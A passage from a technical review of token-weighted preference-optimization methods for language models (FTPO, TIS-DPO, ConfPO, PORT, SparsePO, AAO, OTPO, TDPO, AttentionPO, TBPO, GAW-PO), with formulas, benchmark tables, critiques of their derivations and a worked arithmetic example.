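over the chosen tokens. A token has full weight while Δ is 0 or less. The weight then shrinks, reaching zero at Δ = 2. If "Elara" starts 7 above "Nadia", training therefore keeps pushing until "Nadia" leads by 2, and then stops. DPO has no such stopping point.

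The other two parts keep logits near their values in the reference model. One penalises the squared change in the chosen and rejected logits, but only beyond the first 0.5. The other penalises any change in the logits of all other tokens, and does so more strongly. Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits rather than use a KL penalty because probabilities must add up to 1. When "Elara" loses probability, unrelated tokens gain some even if their logits stay the same, and a KL penalty would discourage that harmless gain.

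They also trained Gemma-3-12B with DPO on the same data, using one chosen token per example. Language models judged the writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
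| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO beat DPO on every measure, though with the shorter list it still lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. DPO did worse partly because it used a β of 0.1. In a test with 1,000 phrases, raising β to 1 kept DPO's loss of writing quality below 1%, but DPO then removed only 75% of the listed phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO.

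The safeguards matter as much as the choice of token. When Paech and colleagues raised the stopping point from 2 to 16, the writing score fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. When they removed the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits, the score fell to 39.7. The method worked less well on Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed 66% of the listed phrases. That model was so easily damaged that they trained only its output layer.

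### Where the probability goes

Training on one-token pairs can still move probability away from the preferred token, as in the "No" over "Never" experiments by Razin and colleagues. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the squeezing effect, which shifts probability to the token that is already most likely, is stronger when the rejected token was already improbable. Pivotal token search takes its tokens from the model's own completions, so they are seldom very improbable, which should limit the squeezing effect.

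FTPO guards against displacement more directly, by keeping the other logits nearly fixed and raising several acceptable tokens at once. With the default settings, the chosen logits rose by 1.2 on average, the rejected ones fell by 3.9 and the rest fell by 0.3. Without the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits, even the chosen ones fell by 2.9. These penalties apply only at the position being trained, but the same parameters produce the model's predictions at every other position, and the loss does not constrain those.

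### Faults without a deciding token

Some wrong solutions have no cliff token to train on. When a problem is beyond the model's ability, the chance of success is near zero from the start and can't drop sharply. Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in Llama-3.2-1B's 30 wrong solutions to the 2025 AIME, where the chance of success stayed below 5% throughout.

In other solutions, the damage builds up gradually. When Ko and colleagues measured success only at the ends of four-token stretches, 40% of the stretches with a sharp overall drop contained no single token that met their threshold. Of the solutions with at least one cliff token, 47% had several, so correcting one may not be enough. About a third still reached the right answer, often because the model fixed its mistake.

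Phrases can have the same problem. In the pattern "It's not X, it's Y", the opening words are a problem only when the second half follows, so penalising them would discourage many good sentences. Paech and colleagues demonstrate removing this pattern only while the model is writing, using a program that detects the finished pattern, goes back and has the model try again. With long lists of phrases, the program cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%.

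Identifying pivotal and cliff tokens also requires an answer that a program can check. An essay with a weak argument has no success probability to estimate, and its weakness may not begin at any particular word.

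## How can the tokens that matter be found when nobody has marked them?

Most preference pairs have no tests, answer key or error labels to show where the worse response went wrong. Several methods estimate token weights for such pairs from the probabilities one or two models assign to the tokens, a model's internal states, or the text of the two responses.

These signals do not all measure the same thing. A token's importance is how much it affects the output, and its blame is whether it made the response worse. Suppose a model answering the pens question begins with "12" 60% of the time and with words such as "There" otherwise. Choosing "12" affects everything after it, so the token is important, but it doesn't make the response worse. If the model then writes "34", that token is both important and to blame. Most of the methods measure importance, or how much the two responses have in common,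 and assume that this identifies the tokens worth training on.

### Contrasting two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, come closest to estimating blame. They compare two versions of the model, π₊, pushed toward good answers, and π₋, pushed toward bad ones. A token that π₊ finds more probable than π₋ does counts as good. The weights for the chosen and rejected responses are

u_t = exp( s_t ) and v_t = exp( −s_t ), with s_t = log[ π₊(y_t) / π₋(y_t) ]

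where s_t may not go below −0.5 or above 1.5. A chosen token therefore gets a weight between 0.61 and 4.48, and a rejected token gets one between 0.22 and 1.65. In a shared opening the two weights differ unless s_t is 0, so training pushes a token up if π₊ favours it and down if π₋ does. The full loss also contains a KL term for each token, but removing it made little difference.

Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways:

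- They prompted one model to be harmless and then to be harmful.
- They fine-tuned one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones.
- They ran DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped.

The table shows how many answers to harmful requests were judged safe by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH are the preference datasets used for training.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2-7B, Anthropic-HH | Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH |
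|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% |
| TIS-DPO, prompted models | 75.9% | 55.9% | 80.1% | 61.8% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Prompting alone helped only on pairs that the model had written itself, where it raised the share of safe answers from 49.8% under plain DPO to 68.3%. The two trained versions also beat PPO, KTO and token-level DPO, while the answers stayed about as helpful as before, as scored by a reward model.

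Better-placed weights may not explain all of these large gains. The trained versions of π₊ and π₋ learned from the same pairs that TIS-DPO then weights, so π₊ will usually favour chosen tokens and π₋ rejected ones, which puts most weights above 1. The limits also allow much larger weights on the chosen side, and the extra upward push resembles a likelihood term. In a summarization test, the chosen response's weighted log-ratio rose under TIS-DPO, while its log-ratio fell under plain DPO.

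Liu and colleagues ran two controls. Setting every weight to 1, which removes both the targeting and the added weight, gave 74.9%. Random weights gave 21%, but they ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If that range is taken literally, about a quarter of the weights were negative and trained their tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would be a cleaner test.

The best version needs two extra DPO runs before the main one. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) transfers such weights from a large model to a smaller one with a different tokenizer. It combines the weights over stretches of text that begin and end at the same characters in both tokenizations.

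### Using the policy's own probabilities

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, need no second model. Their mask keeps the tokens about which the policy is least confident:

weight = 1 if p_t ≤ the average token probability in that response, otherwise 0

Each response has its own average, which changes during training. About 40% of tokens pass at first, and 45% to 49% pass by the end.

The mask keeps improbable tokens because they have larger gradients, as the first section explained. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this with measurements during training. The mask therefore keeps the tokens that would have dominated the update anyway and removes many small contributions from predictable ones. Because it selects tokens by their influence on the update, it can keep an unusual but excellent word and remove a mistake that the model makes with confidence.

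ConfPO's main version builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length, uses no reference model and sets a minimum margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Yoon and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On the versions that their developers had not instruction-tuned, SimPO scored 27.1% and 27.0%, and ConfPO scored 28.9% and 28.3%. Keeping the same number of tokens at random lowered the scores to 23.3% and 24.0%, so the choice of tokens matters. Training only on the high-probability tokens brought no benefit. But on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ConfPO led SimPO by only 0.3 points. The mask adds no computation because training already produces the probabilities.

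Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use the same probabilities to limit the damage from wrong labels, which mark the worse response as the better one. PORT ranks each token's probability among all tokens in the training batch. It then gives position t the same weight in both responses:

w_t = 1.5 · exp( −0.3 · (R_t − C_t) )

C_t is the share of tokens in the batch that are less probable than the chosen token at position t, and R_t is the same share for the rejected token. If the rejected token ranks far above the chosen one, PORT lowers the weight because the label may be wrong.

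Zhu and colleagues derive an ideal weight that falls as the chance of a wrong label and the size of the gradient rise. The difference in rank is a substitute that takes little compute. Its correlation with the quantity it replaces was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

A correct label can also produce such a difference, for example if the model gives "34" a probability of 95% and "36" only 3%. With PORT, the model then learns less from a pair it badly needs. Comparing tokens by position is another weakness, because one extra word in either response shifts every later token out of line.

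In their tests, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the labels. With 30% flipped in AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, LLaMA2-7B had a GPT-judged win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 64.8% with SamS, which selects whole pairs for training, and 56.8% with DPO. On Qwen3-4B, SamS and PORT were nearly level, at 53.8% and 53.6%. On Anthropic-HH, raising the flipped share from 20% to 40% lowered the rate of safe answers from 45% to 38% under DPO, but only from 56% to 53% under PORT.

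None of the rival methods in these tests weights tokens. PORT's weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02, so they also act like raising β by roughly half. Plain DPO with that larger β would be the natural control. PORT needs no extra backward pass, but it needs several pairs in each batch. For a small Qwen model, the win rate was 44.3% with 16 pairs per batch and 39.1% with one.

### Learning the weights during training

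Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, let training set the weights. For each layer l of the frozen reference model, they turn the hidden state h_l at a token into a number and then combine the layers:

m_l = max( 0, w_l · h_l + b_l )

weight = max( 0, Σ c_l · m_l )

SparsePO trains w_l, b_l and c_l together with the policy. The cut-off at 0 removes many tokens, while the others can have any positive weight. SparsePO also weights each token's KL penalty, using either the same weight or a second one learned in the same way. A variant called MaPO sets the weights by how strongly the reference model's internal units respond to each token compared with the rest of the response, instead of learning them.

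The same function weights both responses, so a shared opening still cancels in the log-ratio part of the loss. After the opening, training sets the weights to whatever lowers the loss, so it can raise them on tokens where the policy already separates the two responses, whether or not those tokens contain an error.

The learned weights looked sensible when Christopoulou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the simple task of writing positive film reviews. They were concentrated on phrases that express an opinion, such as "watch it again". About 80% of the weights on log-ratios were 0 early in training, but in some runs only 20% were 0 by the end.

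Programs were harder. Christopoulou and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on passing and failing solutions to 183 programming problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Training | HumanEval, one attempt | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 17.8% | 59.6% |
| Plain DPO | 14.6% | 21.4% | 62.4% |
| SparsePO, one set of weights | 14.2% | 20.9% | 64.8% |
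| SparsePO, separate weights for the KL penalty | 14.4% | 19.8% | 62.0% |

Only one version of SparsePO solved more programming problems than DPO, and only when it had 100 attempts at each. Christopoulou and colleagues say it is hard to tell which tokens make a program run correctly. The focused methods for code avoid this difficulty by comparing a working program with a faulty one.

Before preference training, Pythia-1.4B averaged 7.2 on a set of reasoning and instruction benchmarks. After training on Anthropic-HH dialogues, it averaged 5.7 with DPO and 6.7 and 6.3 with the two versions of SparsePO, so SparsePO's token weights only reduced the loss of ability. They add few parameters, about one vector for each layer.

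### Comparing the text of the two responses

Three methods look for text that the responses share, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), reduce the weight of shared tokens. They use the model's embedding layer, which stores one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score S is its highest similarity to any token in the other response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A small network sets two thresholds, a and b, with a above b:

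- if S > a, the weight is (1 − S)²;
- if S lies between b and a, the weight is 1;
- if S < b, the weight is 1 + S.

(The printed formula for S divides by each token's own maximum, which would give every token a score of 1, so the code presumably rescales in another way.) Oddly, the last rule gives a token with no counterpart a weight of 1, but gives a higher weight to a token with a slightly similar counterpart.

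The AAO paper argues that training makes little progress because DPO pushes tokens shared by the preferred and rejected responses in opposite directions. This can be a problem only after the point where the two responses first differ, because the pushes on a shared opening cancel exactly.

AAO also adds a likelihood term on the chosen response. Li and colleagues present the term as part of an auxiliary loss for tuning the thresholds, but its formula doesn't contain the thresholds, so it can only train the language model. Results were best with the whole auxiliary loss, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. AAO lengthened a training run on Mistral-7B from 77.8 to 78.1 minutes.

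*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* replaces similarity with a simple count. Its mask drops every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the text in the first 4,000 training pairs:

weight = 0 if the token's frequency > 0.002, otherwise 1

This adds only a counting step and removes about 50 token types, including "the", "and", commas and formatting marks, which together make up 36% to 41% of the text.

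The evidence for the mask comes from a test with PairRM, a model that compares responses. PairRM's choice matched the human label 67.8% of the time on complete answers from Anthropic-HH. Agreement fell to 51.7%, close to chance, when only the frequent tokens were left. It was 61.4% with the frequent tokens deleted and 56.7% with an equal number of random tokens deleted. So in ordinary conversation, common words carry little information about which response people prefer. The result may not hold for arithmetic or structured text, where digits and symbols are common and determine which answer is better.

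The mask's effect also depends on how many token types it covers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking 50 types raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1%. Masking about 25 types instead lowered it to 48.2%, and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.7%. A real benefit from masking common words is unlikely to reverse between 25 and 50 types, so the choice of 50 may be partly overfitted to this benchmark.

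In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (OTPO), Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) instead give more weight to content that the two answers share. They reason that two answers sampled from the same model will agree on the part that answers the question and differ in the padding. If both answers name Paris as the capital of France, "Paris" should count for more than the remarks around it.

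Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. OTPO applies it to the tokens of the two responses. Let Γ_ij be the amount that chosen token i sends to rejected token j, and d_ij the distance between their hidden states in the model's last layer. These states, unlike AAO's embeddings, reflect the preceding text. OTPO chooses Γ to minimise

Σ Γ_ij · d_ij + ε₁ · Σ Γ_ij · log Γ_ij + ε₂ · D

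where D grows as any token's total departs from 1, its weight in plain DPO. The weight of chosen token i is then

u_i = τ · ( Σ_j Γ_ij ) / ( Σ Γ )

with the sum in the denominator running over all pairs of tokens. Rejected tokens get their weights in the same way. Here τ is the length of the shorter response, so both responses have the same total weight. A token with a close counterpart sends more and gets a higher weight.

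An ablation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates the effects of the two parts of this design. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.1% and OTPO 53.4%. Spreading the same total weight evenly over each response's tokens, without matching them, gave 52.6%. Giving both responses the same total weight therefore accounts for about 4.5 points of the gain, and the choice of tokens for less than 1. Training takes slightly longer with OTPO.

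AAO and OTPO treat shared text in opposite ways, yet both beat DPO, so a better score alone isn't enough to show that either method found the tokens that matter.

### Different signals on the same pair

The pens pair shows more directly what the formulas select. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- The policy gives "12", "×", "3" and "=" probabilities of 60%, 80%, 98% and 95%. The rest are as before: 95% for "36", 3% for "34", and 95% or 70% for each ending word, depending on the number before it.
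- For TIS-DPO, π₊ and π₋ give "36" probabilities of 95% and 40%, give "34" probabilities of 2% and 40%, and agree elsewhere.
- AAO finds "36" and "34" moderately similar, which places them between its thresholds.
- OTPO matches each token only with its counterpart. Its weights are then proportional to exp( −d / (ε₁ + 2ε₂) ), and the exponent is 0 for the opening, −1 for the number and −0.2 for the ending.
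- For PORT, a probability of 95% exceeds that of 60% of the tokens in the batch, 70% exceeds 35% of them, and 3% exceeds 5%.
- The frequency mask uses the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, which splits numbers into digits.

| Method | "36" in the chosen response | "34" in the rejected response | "pens in the boxes" in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | 2.38 | 1.65 | 1 |
| ConfPO | 0 | 1 | 0 |
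| AAO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PORT | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.62 |
| OTPO | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Frequency mask | "3": 0, "6": 1 | "3": 0, "4": 0 | "pens", "boxes": 1; "in", "the": 0 |

TIS-DPO, ConfPO and AAO all give the wrong number more weight than the correct words after it. AAO does best here, because it removes all the shared text and keeps both numbers. ConfPO drops "36", which the model is already confident about, and keeps the harmless "12". PORT barely distinguishes the error from the ending, and OTPO gives the error the lowest weight in the response.

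The frequency mask fails for a more accidental reason. The published list of frequent tokens for Qwen2.5 includes the digits 0 to 5 but not 6, so the loss raises the probability of "6" without lowering that of "4". It also still penalises "pens" and "boxes" for following the wrong number.

Small changes can also defeat the three methods that work. Suppose two of the pens are broken, and the responses continue:

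- chosen: "12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 2 = 34 working pens"
- rejected: "12 × 3 = 34, 34 − 2 = 32 working pens"

The wrong product in the rejected response, "34", now also appears in the chosen response as the correct final answer. Its embedding is the same in both responses, so AAO gives it a similarity of 1 and a weight of 0, which removes the mistake from the loss.

ConfPO fails on the original pair if the model is sure of its mistake. If "34" has a probability of 90%, the average for the rejected response rises from 68% to 78%. The wrong number is now above the average and drops out, while the ending words, at 70%, fall below it and stay in. ConfPO then penalises "pens in the boxes" and spares the error. (Near-certain mistakes are hard to train away in any case, as the experiments with cliff tokens found.)

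TIS-DPO avoids both failures as long as π₊ and π₋ assign different probabilities to the mistaken tokens. But the two models learn from whole responses, so they pick up anything that separates good answers from bad ones. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be blunt, π₋ will give blunt wording a higher probability, and TIS-DPO will penalise that wording even in a response whose real fault is a wrong number.

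### Scores from model judges

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from chat benchmarks on which another language model picks the better answer. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a control from the same experiments. The judges, training data and settings differ between rows, so the methods can't be ranked from this table. The next section gives direct comparisons and covers weights taken from gradients and from attention.

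| Method | Model | Plain DPO | Control | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat | 25.4% | 24.0% (random tokens) | 28.3% |
| AAO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.9% | 36.4% (random weights) | 48.1% |
| OTPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1% | 52.6% (even weights, equal totals) | 53.4% |
| Frequency mask | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.4% | 50.2% (50 random token types) | 53.1% |

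ConfPO's random mask is a fair test of its token selection because it keeps as many tokens as the real mask. Masking fifty token types drawn at random from a large vocabulary is a weaker control. Those types occur rarely, so masking them changes little and a score close to DPO's is expected.

All four methods used training pairs made from answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and the two responses in such a pair usually differ throughout. A judge's verdict on a chat answer also depends on tone, format and completeness, and seldom on a single token. A higher win rate is therefore only indirect evidence that a method handles near-identical pairs well or removes specific errors. The size of a gain can also depend on the benchmark. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, AAO's lead over DPO was 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 13.1 on Arena-Hard.

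The OTPO paper acknowledges that GPT-4 may be a biased judge and adds a small human test. Two experts compared each method's answers to 50 questions with the starting model's answers. They preferred OTPO's answers 62% and 64% of the time, and DPO's 46% and 50%. For the first expert, the gap between the methods was eight answers. The correlation between the two experts' judgments was only 0.37.

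## Is weighting tokens justified in theory and in controlled tests?

The DPO loss is an exact reformulation of the problem of maximizing a policy's reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. This equivalence doesn't hold with arbitrary token weights, so a weighted loss needs either a new derivation or good experimental evidence.

### Where the derivation breaks

The penalty in the reward problem is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. This average is a KL divergence, and the formula for the best policy depends on a KL divergence reaching its minimum only when two distributions match. A weighted loss corresponds to penalizing the average of Σ w_t · a_t, where w_t is a token's weight and a_t is its log-ratio. In general, this average is not a KL divergence, so the formula no longer gives the best policy.

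To see the gap in a small example, suppose only "36" and "34" can follow "12 × 3 =", the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The table compares the policy that fits unlimited preference data under the weighted loss with the policy that maximizes reward minus the weighted penalty.

| Weight on "36" | Weight on "34" | Probability of "36" from the loss | Best probability of "36" |
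|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 67% |

The two policies agree only when both tokens have the same weight. This is because the derivative of the weighted penalty contains an extra term for each token, equal to β times the token's weight, and these terms cancel only between tokens of equal weight. Halving both weights has the same effect as halving β.

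The equivalence does survive for one kind of weight. Suppose the weight at each position depends only on s, the prompt and the response so far, so that every possible next token has the same weight w(s). Let V(s) be the best achievable reward from s onwards, minus the penalties still to come. For every next token z, the best policy satisfies

β · w(s) · log[ π_opt(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ] = V(s followed by z) − V(s)

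At the end of a response, V is simply the reward. Adding these equations along the response therefore cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

β · Σ w(s_t) · a_t = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared, just as β · log Z(x) does in the original derivation. The weighted loss is therefore exact if every weight is positive.

Few methods meet this condition. It requires equal weights on "36" and "34", because both follow the same text, and equal weights throughout a shared opening. One-sided weights violate it at the first token. Weights computed from the finished response usually violate it too, because they depend on later text. Dutulescu and colleagues call the GAW-PO loss a surrogate because its weights are not a consistent function of the preceding text across both responses.

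A surrogate objective can still train a model well, but the theory no longer predicts which policy training will approach, and β is no longer exactly the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### A constraint at every token

Token-level DPO (TDPO) keeps every weight at 1 and changes the constraint instead. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a separate problem for each prefix, meaning the prompt and the response so far. The policy should choose good next tokens while staying close to the reference model at that point. Let Q(s, z) be the expected reward if the model writes token z after prefix s and the reference model writes the rest. The best policy then satisfies

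Q(s, z) = β · log[ π_opt(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ] + β · log Z(s)

DPO's partition function depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the two responses are compared. At the token level, it depends on the prefix and no longer cancels once the responses diverge, because their prefixes then differ.

Zeng and colleagues remove it by replacing Q with the advantage, which is Q minus its average over the reference model's next tokens. Z(s) is the same for every next token, so the subtraction eliminates it and leaves a KL divergence:

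advantage(s, z) = β · log[ π_opt(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ] + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π_opt ) at s

Adding the advantages over each response gives a new margin. With m for the plain DPO margin, and K_w and K_l for the sums of these divergences over the chosen and rejected responses,

m_TDPO = m + β · ( K_w − K_l )

In this first version, increasing the margin also rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model on the chosen response. The second version, TDPO2, therefore treats K_w as a constant when computing gradients and multiplies the added term by a factor α, usually 0.5. These changes are practical choices and do not follow from the derivation.

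They also matter for near-identical pairs. In the first version, the divergences at shared prefixes appear in both sums and cancel. TDPO2 keeps only the gradient from the rejected side, so training pulls the policy back towards the reference model at every shared prefix. One of those prefixes is "12 × 3 =", where the model chooses between "36" and "34", so TDPO2 resists change at the position where the pair is meant to change the policy.

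Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH dialogues. TDPO2 scored 67.3% on their measure of agreement with preferences, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and its responses were more varied. Later tests on larger models have been less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025) found that TDPO scored very close to DPO on three chat benchmarks, while its own method, which guides DPO with an existing token-level reward, did much better. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, TDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 37.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 49.0% for DPO. That test tried only two values of β for TDPO, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

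### Weights from the model's attention

The same paper derives a loss with weights in both the reward and the penalty. The weights in each response average 1, and the derivation follows DPO's but uses weighted log-probabilities. It has the problem described above, because the objective averages over responses drawn from the policy, but the weighted log-probabilities belong to a different distribution. The two therefore don't combine into a KL divergence. The paper describes its solution as "near-optimal" and the true optimum as intractable.

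It also proves a bound on the distance between the two policies. If every weight is within δ of 1, every token's log-ratio is at most C in absolute value, and responses average L tokens under every policy involved, then the total variation distance is at most 2 · √(δ · C · L). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of responses, so it never exceeds 1.

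The bound is too loose to be useful with the paper's own weights. For one of its models, the largest share of attention in a chosen response averaged 12.4%, and the average length was 269 tokens. This gives a weight of about 33, so δ is at least 32. The bound falls below 1 only if C is less than about 0.00003, which would mean training had barely changed the model.

The paper's method, AttentionPO, takes its weights from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to its current computation:

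1. The reference model reads both responses and names the better one with a single token, "A" or "B". The prompt doesn't reveal which response is the chosen one.
2. At the model's last layer, the method records how much attention that verdict pays to each response token.
3. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results.
4. It rescales the weights to average 1 in each response and sets the first token's weight to 1, because models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is.

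Weighting tokens by attention adds two forward passes per pair and needs no extra model. However, attention measures which tokens the model uses to judge the responses, and these may not be the tokens that made a response worse. In the training data, the tokens with the highest average weights were mostly words such as "True", "Yes" and "No", and parts of negations such as "doesn".

The table gives results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

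| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on chat | None | 9.2% | 4.6% | 5.47 | 9.9% |
| | Plain DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| | AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 33.6% | 32.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
| | Plain DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
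| | AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |

AttentionPO's gains over DPO are large but inconsistent. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO by 11 points with the first model and lost by 2 with the second, while the length-controlled win rates show the opposite pattern. The DPO models were existing checkpoints from another group, so differences in training settings may have contributed to these results.

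No experiment used random or shuffled weights. The closest thing to a control was training each model with the other's attention weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with the weaker model's attention weights, scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below plain DPO, and 45.7% on Arena-Hard, well below it. So the placement of the weights affects the result, and unequal weights alone bring no benefit. Restoring the first token's excess weight, about 8% of the total, changed the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores by about a point or less, although MT-Bench fell to 6.93.

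### A preference model for each token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* to both TDPO and TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by contrasting two models. They argue that both methods still assume people's preferences depend on a single score for the full response, and only divide that score among tokens. Neither method's loss requires the policy to make the best choice at each prefix.

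Their alternative, TBPO, applies the Bradley-Terry model at every position. It assumes that the chosen response's next token, after the chosen prefix, is preferable to the rejected response's next token after the rejected prefix. The prefixes usually differ, so a correction has to account for one being better than the other before the next token arrives. In the version called TBPO-Q, a small added network estimates a baseline b for each prefix, which stands for log Z(s). In its simplest form, the loss is the average over positions t of

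−log σ( β · [ a_t(chosen) − a_t(rejected) + b_t(chosen) − b_t(rejected) ] )

TBPO-A uses advantages instead and replaces the baseline with an estimate of the KL divergence at each prefix. Both versions stop at the end of the shorter response, so they don't use the rest of the longer one.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, minimising the TBPO loss recovers the best policy for TDPO's per-prefix problem. The proof assumes that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model at each position, but the data contain only one label for each pair of full responses, which TBPO applies to every position.

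The pens pair shows how this can go wrong. The opening still cancels, and the loss pushes "36" up and "34" down. After that, "pens" following "36" is labelled better than "pens" following "34". DPO scales all its pushes by one factor, which shrinks once the model separates the two numbers. TBPO has a separate factor for each position, so the push on "pens" can remain strong after the model has learned the arithmetic. TBPO-Q can avoid this if its baseline learns that a prefix containing "36" is better. TBPO-A has no such trained baseline. The advantage of "pens" should be near zero after either number, so the preference model predicts an even choice, but the label still marks "pens" after "36" as better.

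The probability model has another inconsistency. It multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the probability that one partial response is preferred to another. In the pens pair, each of the four shared opening tokens has a probability of 1/2, so the product is already 1/16 before the responses differ. Swapping the responses also gives 1/16, so the two probabilities add up to 1/8 at that point instead of 1.

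The experimental results are nevertheless good. The table shows averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Plain DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

TBPO beat the next-best method by 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.6 on Llama. Its answers to 200 Anthropic-HH prompts also won more often under two judge models, despite being shorter. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to the per-position loss, since the two versions scored almost the same. TBPO uses a more flexible function than the logistic one above, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because a method that applies the same function to full responses scored below DPO on both models. However, averaging over positions also reduces the influence of long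 responses, and no other method in the table does this.

### Weights from the direction of the gradient

In GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues estimate whether penalising a rejected token would undo what the model learns from the chosen response, but they do not claim an exact derivation. If raising the token's probability would change the parameters in much the same way as raising the chosen response's probability, penalising the token works against the chosen response, so the token should get a low weight.

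The method calculates the weights before training:

1. For each pair, it computes the gradient of the chosen response. It rescales each token's part by 1/(2(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate the sum. It also averages these gradients over the full dataset.
2. For each rejected token, it computes the gradient of the log-probability and takes its dot product with both the pair's direction and the dataset's direction. The larger of the two products becomes the token's score, s_t.
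3. It divides the scores by the largest absolute score in the response, M, and sets the weight to σ( −s_t / M ).

Gradients over all 7 billion parameters would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues attach a small adapter that captures the main components of each weight matrix. The adapter has about 160 million parameters and is used only for measurement. Training still updates the full model.

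TI-DPO (Ning Yang and co-authors, 2026) also takes its weights from gradients, but it measures how strongly the model's output depends on each token. It combines this measure with a bell-shaped curve over token positions. In TI-DPO, a large gradient marks a token as influential, whether the token is right or wrong. GAW-PO's score has a sign, so it can distinguish a token that supports the chosen response from one that conflicts with it.

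The table illustrates the calculation with the pens pair. It uses the probabilities from the previous section and the simplifications from the section on likelihood displacement, and also assumes that each opening token has a single competitor. The middle column uses only the pair's own direction. The last column adds a dataset direction that is unrelated to these tokens and so contributes a score of 0.

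| Rejected token | Weight, pair direction only | Weight, with an unrelated dataset direction |
|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| "×" | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| "3" and "=" | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.49 and 0.47 |
| "34" | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Each word of "pens in the boxes" | 0.40 | 0.32 |

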